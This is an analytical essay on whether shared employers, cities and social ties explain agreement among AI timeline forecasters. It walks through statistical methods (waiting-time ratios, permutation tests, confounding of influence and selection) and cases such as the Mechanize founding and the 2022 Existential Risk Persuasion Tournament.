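Differences in definition explain much of the spread in the table, but not all of it. Greenblatt's median for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks works out at about mid-2034. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI is roughly as demanding, but its experts' median is about 2050, some sixteen years later. That median assumes AGI arrives this century, which the experts gave an 80% chance. Without that assumption, their forecasts imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so the gap is wider than sixteen years. This looks like a real disagreement between people close to the producers and a broader panel.

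### Ratios of waiting times

The gap between two medians in years is a misleading measure of disagreement. A two-year gap between 2028 and 2030 can change what a government does now, while a two-year gap between 2068 and 2070 hardly matters. Forecasters also tend to be more uncertain about events they expect later. It is usually better to compare how long each of them expects to wait. If *t* is the date of the forecasts and m₁ and m₂ are the earlier and later medians, the measure is

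r = (m₂ − t) / (m₁ − t)

A ratio of 1 means the medians are the same. If "mid-2028" and "mid-2030" mean 1 July, Kokotajlo's median was 2.25 years from April 2026 and Lifland's was 4.25 years, so r = 1.9. "Mid" is vague, and shifting each date by a couple of months either way puts r between about 1.7 and 2.1.

Three months earlier, their medians of late 2029 and early 2032 implied waits of about 3.8 and 6.2 years, a ratio of 1.6. By April, the gap in years had shrunk slightly but the ratio had grown. Neither change is good evidence that their views of AI were converging or diverging. The ratio rises when two forecasters bring their dates forward by similar amounts, and also when they leave them unchanged as time passes. If both men had kept their April dates for a year, their waits would have fallen to 1.25 and 3.25 years, and the ratio would have reached 2.6. The ratio is therefore much more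 reliable for comparing pairs of forecasters at one date than for following one pair over time.

Cotra and Greenblatt worked for different organisations in April 2026, yet their medians for parity in AI research give a ratio of only about 1.3. They agreed more closely than Kokotajlo and his colleague Lifland did. This difference may mean little, because the forecasters' definitions differ slightly and their views change. Greenblatt wrote that his dates had moved moderately later in the previous week just from thinking about them. A commenter whose figures match Greenblatt's, responding to the update by Kokotajlo and colleagues, first placed himself between Kokotajlo and Lifland, then decided he was close to Lifland. Changes like these could easily produce a small difference in ratio.

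### How much of the disagreement is between organisations

Ratios compare two people at a time. To find out whether colleagues agree more than outsiders do, we can split the total disagreement into a part between organisations and a part within them. Let xᵢ be the logarithm of forecaster *i*'s waiting time, x̄ the average over everyone, and x̄ⱼ the average at organisation *j*, which has nⱼ forecasters. The share of variance that lies between organisations is

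Σ nⱼ(x̄ⱼ − x̄)² / Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

The share is 0 if every organisation has the same average and 1 if colleagues agree perfectly but their organisations differ. Logarithms are useful because they turn equal ratios into equal distances.

Suppose two forecasters at one organisation expect to wait 2 and 4 years, and two at another expect to wait 4 and 8. The base-2 logarithms of these waits are 1 and 2 at the first organisation and 2 and 3 at the second. The organisations' averages are therefore 1.5 and 2.5, and the overall average is 2. The numerator is 2 × 0.25 + 2 × 0.25 = 1 and the denominator is 1 + 0 + 0 + 1 = 2, so half of the variance lies between the organisations.

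Chance alone would produce a good part of the one-half share. If *N* forecasters were assigned at random to *k* organisations, the average share would be (k − 1)/(N − 1), which is a third in this example. With six producers, lowering that average to 10% would require 51 forecasters, and the four nonprofits on the list have little more than sixty staff in total. With one forecaster per organisation, the share is always 100%, whatever the forecasters believe.

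The current table can't support this calculation, since the AI Futures Project is the only organisation with several people forecasting exactly the same event. A proper test of whether connected people agree more would need each producer to collect answers to the same question on the same date.

### Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil since 2023

The best published comparison of forecasters from different organisations is *AI Timelines*, a dialogue from November 2023. Habryka brought together Cotra (then at Open Philanthropy), Kokotajlo (then at OpenAI) and Erdil (then at Epoch). They spent three hours writing to one another about when AI would be able to do 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40.

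Measured by ratio, Cotra was almost exactly halfway between the other two, since her forecast was 3.3 times as long as Kokotajlo's and Erdil's was 3.1 times as long as hers. Measured in years, the gaps are 9 and 27, which makes Erdil look like the outlier. A later commenter on *AI Timelines* also compared forecasts by ratio, placing himself halfway between Cotra and Kokotajlo "in geometric mean", which is √(4 × 13), or 7.2 years.

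The three had ties to one another. Open Philanthropy had worked closely with Epoch since Epoch's launch, and Kokotajlo and Cotra both used Cotra's computation-based method, as extended by Tom Davidson. Cotra also counted Kokotajlo among a small group whose views in 2020 had turned out better than hers.

Kokotajlo and Cotra disagreed mostly about quantities. His estimate of the computation needed was lower by a few powers of ten, because he put less weight on comparisons with the human brain and expected AI to need little training on long tasks. Cotra thought AI was still poor at learning unfamiliar skills from a few examples and too likely to fail on strange inputs. She expected companies to overcome both problems, but with more computation and more tinkering. Kokotajlo also thought transformative AI would probably arrive before AI companies had used up the chips they could quickly buy, while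 Cotra thought it would probably come after, when growth would depend on building more chip factories.

Erdil disagreed for a different reason. He gave only a 50% chance that he would look back in 30 years and think Davidson's model had captured most of what mattered. He said he would have agreed with Cotra if he had been sure of the model. If it was wrong, he saw no other clear route to AGI and expected a much longer wait. A rough calculation shows how this could produce his median of 40 years. If the model gives an 80% chance of AGI by year 40, his overall chance of 50% implies only a 20% chance by then in the case where the model is wrong. He and Cotra could therefore agree on nearly every number in the model and still differ threefold on how long AGI will take.

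They also made different allowances for slowdowns, so even this unusually careful comparison didn't hold every condition fixed. Kokotajlo assumed that governments and companies would delay AI by no more than a year. Cotra included regulation and public-relations worries among many things that might slow progress, while Erdil made a general allowance for factors he hadn't thought of.

The dialogue is good evidence that people who know each other's work can disagree by a factor of ten, but not of how much they usually disagree. Habryka invited these three to find out where they disagreed, so he had little reason to choose people with the same forecast.

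All three have since changed employers, and their forecasts have moved closer together. Kokotajlo's 2023 median fell in 2027. The most similar milestone he now forecasts is AI that matches top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. A reader of the April 2026 charts put the median for that milestone at about July 2029, which must be Kokotajlo's forecast because Lifland didn't expect even an automated coder until a year after that. Kokotajlo's date is now about two years later than it was in 2023, though the new milestone may also be harder.

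Cotra moved to METR. Her 2023 median was late 2036, and by April 2026 she expected parity in producing AI, which requires factories as well as remote work, by mid-2032. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she wrote that her forecasts from January 2026 had soon looked too conservative. Erdil co-founded Mechanize. In 2023, his median for a slightly easier version of the full automation of remote work was 2063. In 2025, his median for full automation was about 20 years away, or roughly 2045.

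Measured from April 2026, the wait Erdil forecasts is about six times as long as Kokotajlo's, down from ten times in 2023. The comparison mixes dates and definitions, so the exact ratio means little, but the gap in years has also more than halved. New evidence may well explain this without any personal influence, since anyone watching the models would have had reason to move towards the middle. The same later commenter thought that Kokotajlo's expectations for 2024 had been somewhat too aggressive, and that AI had progressed substantially faster than in the scenario Erdil described as typical.

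### The AI Digest survey

Forecasts for a single year are easier to compare, because everyone answers the same questions and the outcomes are soon known. Around the start of 2025, AI Digest asked people to forecast how AI would progress by the end of the year. Epoch AI, which wrote up the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, counted 421 forecasters. Wiblin gave the number as 413 when describing Cotra's third place.

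AI Digest recruited the respondents mainly through its newsletter and its posts on X, and they were not a cross-section of experts. About 73% reported some professional or academic experience with AI, but four fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and 90% expected this by 2040. Three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that the outcome would be extremely bad, such as human extinction. Agreement within this group partly reflects its recruitment from people who choose to follow the same newsletter.

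| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research engineering (1 = human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
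| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings in four areas. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity and 65% for model autonomy, and OpenAI raised both. It also raised its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, though the median forecaster had given that only a 30% chance. OpenAI removed the fourth category, persuasion.

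The revenue question is the most useful for studying shared errors. Many forecasters who explained their reasoning extended a trend of two- to threefold growth a year, so people who had never met made the same mistake when revenue grew about 4.8-fold. Their starting figure of $4.7 billion was partly out of date, but the main problem was the growth rate. Tripling the correct figure of $6.4 billion would still have given only $19.2 billion.

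The forecasts were too low on revenue, Cybench and biological risk, and too high on SWE-bench and public concern, so excitement about AI doesn't explain all the errors. There is also little evidence that a more sceptical group would have done better. Epoch mentions another study in which superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) and biology experts drastically underestimated how much AI would help people with biological tasks.

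Individual answers varied a good deal. Some RE-Bench forecasts were above 1.82, the highest score the benchmark's published limits allow, and a handful of people expected public concern to pass 5%. Those who expected human-level machines before 2030 also tended to forecast higher benchmark scores. After a year of results, those with later dates had been very slightly more accurate, but the difference could be chance.

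Two forecasters could make nearly identical benchmark predictions every January and remain decades apart on AGI, partly because they disagree about what the benchmarks mean. Epoch gives the example of Lifland and Erdil, who differ crucially on how far progress on benchmarks counts as progress towards automating real work. The published results group people by timeline, not employer, so they don't show whether colleagues gave similar answers.

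### Whether Epoch has its own school of thought

Some people in AI safety believe that Epoch has been an exception to the field's shared opinions. They suspect that views on AGI spread more through friendships and popular writing than through independent reasoning. They argue that few people can build a whole worldview alone, so new ones tend to come from small groups in which a few thinkers supply the main ideas and others work out the consequences. Shared spaces and jobs let these groups do this without constantly deferring to outsiders.

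On this account, Epoch was such a group, with Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Jaime Sevilla among its main thinkers. They are said to have expected AGI later than most of the field did, with a slow transition to it but eventually explosive economic growth. They were also more optimistic about making AI safe and more worried about overregulation. Two other groups are said to hold different sets of beliefs. One, around LessWrong and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks catastrophe is likely and wants to stop or pause AI development. The other, around Constellation, Redwood Research, METR and Anthropic, prefers to work with AI companies on practical safety methods.

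If this is right, agreement between Epoch and METR should count for more than agreement between METR and Redwood. The late dates forecast by four Epoch researchers would also count for less than four independent opinions, since a group that shields itself from outside pressure can still develop its own consensus.

One objection is that Epoch's individual ideas came from the older community and only the combination was new. Another, raised about the safety researchers at Google DeepMind and Constellation, is that opinions probably vary more within such groups than between them. A list of each group's typical beliefs can't settle this, because it doesn't show how much opinions vary within each group.

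The dialogue gives the argument some support, as Erdil's date was by far the latest. But he was one person, and he was developing newer versions of Davidson's model himself, so he hadn't reached his date by ignoring the other camp's work. Epoch also had ties to Davidson, Kokotajlo and Cotra, who were among the people it supposedly differed from. A group can evidently keep a distinctive view while staying closely connected to people who reject it.

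That description may no longer fit. Erdil and Besiroglu have left Epoch, and its survey report differs considerably from Erdil's essay. The report treats the worldview behind *AI 2027*, in which automated research causes a surge in AI's abilities, as at least partly right, and suggests that AI may be "an even bigger deal than we thought". Anyone who counts Epoch as an independent voice for long timelines in 2026 may be relying on the opinions of people who no longer work there.

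## Testing whether connections predict agreement

If connections make forecasts more alike, two forecasters who share an employer or an office should usually give closer dates than two who don't. To check this, a researcher needs a list of forecasters, a record of their ties, and each forecaster's answer to the same question, given on the same day. The calculation is simple, but it is harder to determine how often chance would give the same result and, if connected forecasters do agree more, why.

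### Comparing every pair

The test looks at pairs of people. Six forecasters make 15 pairs. For each pair, the researcher records which ties the two people have and how far apart their forecasts are, then checks whether the gap is smaller among tied pairs. A regression can consider several kinds of tie at once:

gapᵢⱼ = α + β₁ employerᵢⱼ + β₂ cityᵢⱼ + β₃ coauthorᵢⱼ + errorᵢⱼ

Here *employer* is 1 if forecasters *i* and *j* work for the same organisation and 0 if they don't, and the other ties are coded the same way. If β₁ is −2 and the gap is in years, colleagues' dates are two years closer together than the dates of people at different organisations whose other ties are the same. To compare ratios of waiting times instead, the researcher defines the gap as the difference between the logarithms of the two times.

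*Dynamics of Human Social Networks* (2013) separated ties in this way, testing how far closeness, domestic partnership and shared places each explained who interacted with whom. The ties among AI forecasters are harder to separate because they overlap so much. If nearly all the colleagues in the data also live in Berkeley, the regression can't separate the effect of sharing an employer from the effect of sharing a city.

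In an invented example, office A has three forecasters whose median dates for a milestone are 2028, 2029 and 2031, and office B has three whose medians are 2033, 2036 and 2045. The gaps within office A are 1, 2 and 3 years, and those within office B are 3, 9 and 12, so colleagues are 5 years apart on average. The nine pairs from different offices are 8.7 years apart on average. This difference of 3.7 years is good evidence that colleagues agree more only if chance would rarely produce one as large.

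### Why ordinary regression misleads

An ordinary regression treats the 15 gaps as independent, but five of them, ranging from 9 to 17 years, involve the person who said 2045. If that person misread the question, all five gaps are wrong.

The problem gets worse as the list grows. Suppose each of the six gains a colleague in the same office who gives the same date. This doubles the number of people but more than quadruples the number of pairs, from 15 to 66. The regression's p-value, the chance of a difference at least this large in this direction if offices had no bearing on forecasts, falls from about 0.10 to about 0.0001. A calculation based on the number of people gives 0.002, so the regression's p-value is nearly twenty times too small. *Nonparametric Dyadic Quantile Regression* (2026) proves that the uncertainty in its estimate normally shrinks at a rate set by the number of people,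 which grows much more slowly than the number of pairs.

Dekker and Krause (2026), in *Permutation tests for Poisson network regression*, measured how severe this problem can be by simulating networks of 20 to 100 people in which the factor of interest had no effect. A standard test should give a false positive in about 5% of such cases, but in the worst of their conditions it did so in 96%. They modelled counts, such as the number of messages two people exchange, so the 96% figure may not carry over to gaps between forecasts, although the cause of the problem is the same.

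One repair is to keep the regression and correct its margin of error. *Cluster-Robust Variance Estimation for Dyadic Data* (Aronow, Samii and Assenova, 2013) gives a correction that accounts for pairs with a member in common, but it needs a fairly large number of people. In simulated networks of 20 people, Dekker and Krause found that the corrected variance was still only about half of what it should have been. It was sometimes zero or negative, which makes the test impossible.

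### Shuffling the forecasters

A permutation test avoids the problem by comparing the real result with results from random rearrangements of the same people. The researcher calculates the result from the real data, then recalculates it after each of many random shuffles (*Statistical Inference in Political Networks Research*, 2017). The p-value is the share of arrangements that give a result at least as strong as the real one. Nathan Mantel proposed the basic method in 1967, and David Krackhardt adapted it to social networks in the 1980s.

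The researcher should shuffle the people, not the gaps between their dates. Each forecaster takes their date to a new office, and the researcher recalculates all the gaps. The person who said 2045 is still far from everyone else, whichever office they move to. Shuffling the 15 gaps separately would break this pattern and could create impossible data, such as two people who are each within two years of a third but 17 years from each other.

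There are only ten ways to divide six people into two offices of three, so here we can check them all.

| Who shares an office with the 2028 forecaster | Mean gap within offices | Mean gap between offices | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 and 2031 (the real arrangement) | 5.0 | 8.7 | 3.7 |
| 2029 and 2033 | 6.3 | 7.8 | 1.4 |
| 2031 and 2033 | 7.0 | 7.3 | 0.3 |
| 2036 and 2045 | 7.0 | 7.3 | 0.3 |
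| 2029 and 2036 | 7.3 | 7.1 | −0.2 |
| 2029 and 2045 | 7.3 | 7.1 | −0.2 |
| Any of the four other pairs | 8.0 | 6.7 | −1.3 |

The real arrangement gives the largest difference of the ten, because everyone in office A has an earlier date than anyone in office B. But chance alone would produce this result one time in ten, so p = 0.1, which most researchers would not count as a finding. Using ratios of waiting times would not help, because the real arrangement would still rank first out of ten.

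The test is less exact once it includes other factors. Shuffling people is a fair way to test whether employers are related to forecasts at all. But researchers more often want to know whether employers matter after accounting for city, and a simple shuffle of employers also breaks the real link between where people work and where they live. *Finite-sample Valid Permutation Inference under Multi-way Clustering* (2026) warns that for general regressions the classic shuffling tests aren't strictly valid in small samples. A common remedy is to predict employer ties from the other factors, subtract the prediction, and shuffle only the remainder.

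Giving each person their own term in the regression also helps, since some forecasters' predictions are far from everyone else's. In Dekker and Krause's simulations of message counts, allowing for these differences raised the chance of detecting a small real effect from at most 32% to at least 99.9%. This won't work with six forecasters, because six personal terms would use up much of the information in the 15 gaps between pairs of forecasters.

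### Too few forecasters

The smallest p-value the test can give depends on how many ways there are to split the people into two groups. There are 35 ways to split eight people into two groups of four, so the minimum is 0.03. There are 462 ways to split twelve people into two groups of six, so perfect sorting would give p = 0.002, and even the 23rd most extreme split would fall just below the usual threshold of 0.05. The test therefore needs at least about twelve people answering one question on one day to be worth running, and even then it would detect only strong clustering.

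The real field is close to this limit. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead are at the AI Futures Project, Cotra, Greenblatt and Kwa are at METR, and Erdil is at neither. There are 70 ways to split seven people into two groups of three with one left over, so the lowest possible p-value is 1/70, or about 0.014. But the seven haven't all answered the same question on the same date, so nobody can run the test yet.

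With so few people, the test would probably miss a real effect, so a result of p = 0.3 would be almost no evidence that the forecasters are independent. Running several tests also raises the risk of a false positive. A researcher who tests employers, boards, coauthors, cities and conferences separately at the 5% level has about a 23% chance of at least one false positive, if the five tests are independent. Because the count of ties depends so much on the rule for counting them, the researcher should choose that rule and the measure of agreement before looking at the forecasts.

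AI Digest's survey of 421 forecasters would allow a much stronger test because it would provide 88,410 pairs of respondents. But AI Digest would have to know where the respondents worked, and probably few of them belong to a producer.

### Three explanations for agreement

Even if the test finds that colleagues agree more, it would not settle why. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) illustrates the problem with a parent's question, "If your friend jumped off a bridge, would you jump too?" Ian might jump after his friend Joey because Joey's example inspired him. They might have become friends because they both already liked jumping off bridges. Or they might both be on a collapsing bridge, where jumping is sensible.

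Forecasters can agree because of influence, selection or common evidence. Influence occurs if one colleague persuades another to forecast an earlier date. Selection occurs if METR hires two people who already expected rapid progress. Common evidence can also produce agreement if METR publishes a steeper trend and two readers who have never met both change their dates in response.

If Cotra found a mistake in her reasoning and moved her date back by five years, influence would tend to make her colleagues move theirs back too. Under selection alone, their dates would not change. If the mistake was in shared data, everyone who relied on it should revise their dates, including people in other cities.

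*Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) describes how selection can be mistaken for influence. In its example, two students, Pat and Lee, become friends because both were recently injured, and their injuries also make them likely to gain weight. Someone who saw only the friendship and the weight gain might think that weight gain had spread from one student to the other. Similarly, training a language model in 2020 and being shocked by how well it worked could shorten an AI forecaster's timelines and also make them want a job at METR.

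### Shalizi and Thomas's result

Shalizi and Thomas prove that timing alone doesn't establish influence. Lifland's forecast each year could tend to follow Kokotajlo's from the year before without Kokotajlo influencing him. The proof supposes that each person has some lasting, unrecorded trait, such as a willingness to trust trend lines, and that people with similar traits tend to form ties.

1. Last year's forecast by one person is evidence about that person's trait.
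2. If that person has a tie to a second person, it is also evidence about the second person's trait.
3. The second person's trait affects their forecast this year.

The first person's old forecast therefore helps predict the second person's new one, even if the second person never read it. Adding the second person's own earlier forecasts to the regression doesn't solve the problem, because those forecasts reveal the trait only imperfectly. In their terms, influence and unrecorded selection are "generically confounded". Without strong assumptions about how forecasts and ties arise, the same records fit both explanations, and collecting more records of the same kind doesn't help distinguish them.

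Another test looks at ties that run mostly one way, but a one-way pattern can arise without influence. The AI Futures Project uses METR's measurements far more than METR uses the project's forecasts, so influence could make the project's dates follow METR's but not the reverse. Nicholas Christakis and James Fowler inferred influence from a similar asymmetry in friendships in which only one person names the other. Shalizi and Thomas tested that inference by simulating 400 people who had no influence on one another. A hidden trait determined both whom each person named as a friend and how their outcome changed over time. The difference between the two directions still had the same sign in about 77% of 5,000 runs, rather than the 50% expected by chance.

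Influence and selection together can also make a person's background look like the cause of their views. In a second simulation, people of two types started with random choices, then repeatedly copied someone they had a tie to. Most ties were between people of the same type. The choices soon became associated with type, although type had no effect on them, and the association later reversed. Economists and AI researchers could come to forecast different dates in the same way, only because members of each group talk mostly to one another. A survey that found such a difference would not show that training in economics makes people expect slower progress.

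The clearest way around the proof is to measure the trait, or at least every part of it that affects either the ties or the forecasts. If METR hired entirely on a recorded test score, a researcher could compare people with equal scores. But real hiring depends on interviews, referrals and impressions, and Shalizi and Thomas call it utopian to expect to measure everything relevant. They also suggest splitting the whole network into random halves many times and checking whether one half's past predicts the other's future. This test may have very little power, as they acknowledge, and with a few dozen forecasters it would almost certainly find nothing.

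A third person can sometimes serve as a control if selection would have matched them just as closely but they had no chance to exert influence. Future colleagues come close to meeting these conditions. In April 2026, before Greenblatt joined METR, he and Cotra had similar medians for parity in AI research, so working there together can't explain the similarity. They may still have influenced each other, since both had reviewed *AI 2027* and they may have talked for years. But a test that used only their current employers would have counted their agreement as evidence of METR's influence on its staff.

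### Designs that separate the explanations

The most practical design compares forecasts from before and after a move. In another invented case, a forecaster expects to wait three times as long for AGI as the people at her future employer do. A year after she joins, the ratio is 1.5. Over the same period, the ratio for similar forecasters who stayed elsewhere falls from 3 to 2, presumably because they saw the same new evidence. The new employer's influence can therefore account only for the difference between 2 and 1.5.

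Even that may be an overestimate. Someone who is becoming convinced that AI will arrive soon has a reason to apply to METR, and might have kept changing their mind without getting the job. Several forecasts from the years before they joined would show whether their views were already changing.

Greenblatt's move is probably the best of the known moves to study. He published medians for carefully defined milestones shortly before joining METR, so the test only requires him to answer the same questions again. Cotra has forecast for longer, but on different questions, and her 2023 dates predate much of the current evidence. Denain's move from Epoch to METR would help only if he had written down a date before he left. Besiroglu moved again in August 2026, joining Google DeepMind, according to IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), a Chinese news item that relays a Business Insider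 report. More than ten engineers from his start-up, Mechanize, reportedly went too, so his move is a weaker test of a new circle's influence because he took much of his old one with him.

All these cases need a comparison group, because the METR findings of November 2026 led forecasters in many places to shorten their timelines. Anyone who joined METR that autumn would probably have shortened theirs even without the job.

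People who move to another city without changing employers can help separate the effect of location from that of the employer. Epoch's staff mostly work remotely, and it pays more to those who work in the Bay Area, so some may move there while keeping their jobs. If their forecasts then shifted towards those of METR's staff while their remote colleagues' forecasts didn't, the city would be a better explanation than the employer. To test this, Epoch would have to ask its staff for a forecast date every few months, starting before anyone moved.

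Random seating would be better still, because it removes selection. Suppose Constellation, the shared research centre in Berkeley, had twelve new visiting fellows and two rooms with six desks each. It could assign the rooms by lottery, ask everyone for a forecast on the first day and ask again after three months. The permutation test would then go through every assignment the lottery could have produced, of which there are 462 if the rooms are interchangeable. The p-value would be exact even for a group this small when testing the null hypothesis that the rooms affected nobody's forecast. The experiment might still miss a lot of influence, because fellows from both rooms eat lunch together.

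The easiest test doesn't require any forecaster to move. Before a meeting, each forecaster privately writes down a date based on their own judgment, then writes down another date afterwards. If two people start at 2029 and 2037 and finish at 2031 and 2033, the discussion probably brought them together. If both had written 2030 beforehand, the discussion can't have caused their agreement. The AI Futures Project revises its forecasts every few months, so it could start recording these dates at its next update.

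Impressions written down in advance are never completely independent, because colleagues remember earlier conversations. The design therefore measures only the influence of one meeting. Some of that influence is good, since changing a forecast is the right response when a colleague points out a missed fact. Participants should note whether they changed their forecasts because of a new fact or argument, or deferred to the other person because they trusted that person's judgment.

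### The dispute over Mechanize

In April 2025, Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who had all been researchers at Epoch, announced that they were starting Mechanize. Fortune reported that Barnett had already left Epoch and the other two planned to stay for about another month. SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) describes the company's ultimate aim as AI that can do the work of every knowledge worker.

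The announcement angered many people who worry about AI risk. Fortune reported that Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor. Jeroen W, writing on a forum for effective altruists the day after the announcement, feared a repeat of Anthropic, which he saw as another company founded by people with ties to the movement that makes AI more capable. That November, the founders replied in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) that they wanted to engage with critics who said their work would destroy the world, but that there was no standard argument to answer.

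Some critics then said that groups like Epoch should be more careful about whom they employ. They didn't want these groups to hire only people who expect AGI soon, and said that forecasting groups need a range of views to counter bias. Their complaint was that donors had paid for research meant to help AI go well, and three people had used what they learned there to start a company that might speed AI up. They warned that if forecasting groups can't prevent this, donors may stop funding them and colleagues may stop sharing information. They also pointed out that several professions already restrict how people can use what they learn at work.

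An Epoch employee answered that this would probably create an intellectual bubble. If a group hires only people who accept a particular view of AI risk, its forecasts will tend to repeat that view. Others doubted that a group could screen for conduct without also screening for belief. Somebody who thinks AGI is decades away, or that faster progress would save lives, has no reason to promise never to start an AI company. Epoch's director said that its staff hold many different views, and that this helps them work out what will happen. He added that he had become more sceptical of AI risk as he learned more, so commitments shared when people are hired may not last.

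The critics partly answered this by noting that some people who expect AGI late still want to be cautious, so a rule about conduct wouldn't exclude everyone with long timelines. They also worried about the opposite bias. An optimist about AI can find a well-paid job that depends on staying optimistic, as the reported $1.5 billion deal with Google suggests, while there is much less money in concluding that the work is dangerous.

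Both sides are describing selection, and an invented example shows how a rule about conduct could cause it. Suppose 100 people apply to a forecasting group, and half of them expect AGI before 2035. The group asks applicants to promise not to start a company that speeds up AI, but doesn't ask when they expect AGI. Of the half who expect it before 2035, 90% agree to the promise, compared with 30% of the other half. That leaves 45 applicants from the first half and 15 from the second, so three quarters of the remaining pool expects AGI before 2035.

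Departures can have the same effect. Five forecasters at one organisation might have medians of 2031, 2033, 2035, 2045 and 2050, which differ from each other by 10 years on average. If the last two forecasters leave, the average difference falls to less than 3 years. A reader who knew only the group's published forecasts would see them converge, although nobody had changed their mind.

Mechanize is decent evidence that beliefs can come before ties. In *You Better Mechanize*, Zvi strongly disagreed with the founders but thought their decision to start the company was "highly overdetermined" by what they already believed, including that AGI was relatively far off. Erdil had expected a long wait since at least 2023. A map of the field in early 2026 would have shown three people with the same employer and perhaps similar views, and those views helped create the company. But the three had also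 worked together at Epoch, where they could have influenced one another, so their agreement may not be purely the result of selection.

A rule that only protected an employer's confidential information would probably exclude few people because of their forecasts. A promise not to speed up AI is different, because forecasters disagree about whether speeding it up would be harmful. Epoch or METR could measure the effect of such a rule by asking every applicant for a median forecast date and keeping the answers from whoever makes the hiring decisions. If applicants with late dates withdrew more often after reading the rule, it would be selecting for belief, intentionally or not.

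## What existing studies show about affiliation, place and forecasts

Several studies are relevant to these questions, although they group people by community, expertise or location rather than by producer. Two of them put people with opposite views of AI risk in contact for weeks or months, which is fairly close to a test of influence. Others cover whom people trust on AI timelines, or whether people in the same place make similar choices.

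### The 2022 Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, it had 169 participants, including 80 superforecasters with good records on short-term questions and 89 experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats. They forecast disasters up to 2100, along with dozens of nearer events, and could earn money by persuading one another. The tournament defined a "catastrophe" as the death of over 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" as a fall in the population to fewer than 5,000 people.

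| Median forecast for 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The institute reported in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* that the experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI and that few people changed their minds. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters said they had attended an effective altruism meetup. Many people in the movement have worried about AI for years, so the experts' higher estimates of AI risk might simply come from spending time with them.

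A rough calculation suggests that meetup attendance could explain the gap between the two groups' medians. If everyone who had attended a meetup gave a figure above their group's median, the superforecasters' median would be the 55th percentile of non-attendees' answers (50/91), and the experts' median would be the 86th (50/58). Because answers about extinction can range over several powers of ten, the two medians might then differ by a factor of eight even if non-attendees in both groups had identical opinions. But the same medians could also arise if meetups made no difference. Comparing attendees with non-attendees inside each group would separate these possibilities, though it wouldn't show whether meetups make people worried or worried people go to meetups.

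In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, explained that the organisers recruited experts by writing to people in academic labs, industry and think tanks, and by asking their own professional networks to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied. Karger called the result a convenience sample, with experts who were closer to effective altruism, and perhaps younger, than the word "expert" suggests. He would have preferred to start from a defined list, as AI Impacts does when it surveys authors of research papers. Invitations passed through professional networks tend to reach people who know each other, so experts recruited this way may hold fewer independent opinions than the same number picked from a list.

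Among the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One reader took this to mean that joining had been a stranger decision for the experts, and guessed that those who joined were unusually open to unorthodox ideas. If so, personality might explain both why they feared AI and why so many had been to a meetup. The reader suggested giving participants a personality test to check this.

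The lack of persuasion is weaker evidence against influence than it looks, because many participants had little contact with one another. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster whose account Astral Codex Ten quotes, knew of only a small fraction of the other participants. The tournament had 59 questions, and the organisers asked him to focus on at least 15 of them, which left little time for the main disagreements about AI. Another participant recalled being on a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and waiting over a week for a reply. Karger, who read the conversations as they happened, thought some were excellent and others were like two ten-year-olds arguing about something they didn't understand. Colleagues who have lunch together every day could influence each other far more than these participants did.

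Another finding, more useful for a study of forecasters, is that people who gave high figures for AI risk also tended to give high figures for biological and nuclear risks. Karger suggested that they may share a general belief that the world is fragile, or may expect AI to make the other dangers worse. Such a general belief is an unrecorded trait that can make selection look like influence.

The disagreement also depended on how far ahead people were looking. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They also overestimated how worried other participants were. Karger and colleagues think this fits people who look for evidence that confirms their views when no result will soon prove them wrong. Having friends who share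 the worry could have the same effect by making it seem more common than it is. A study that compared colleagues only on their forecasts of next year's benchmark scores could therefore miss most of the difference between communities.

By mid-2025, 38 of the short-term questions had answers. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall, and that both groups had underestimated AI progress. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities they had assigned to the scores that language models later achieved.

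| Benchmark | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |

So the group with more contact with effective altruism was less wrong about AI. Knowledge of the subject may explain this better than community does, but the result still counts against assuming that a connected group forecasts worse than outsiders. It is also a reason for caution about using outsiders as a check, because the superforecasters had much less contact with the movement and erred in the same direction by a larger margin.

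### Eight weeks of argument about AI

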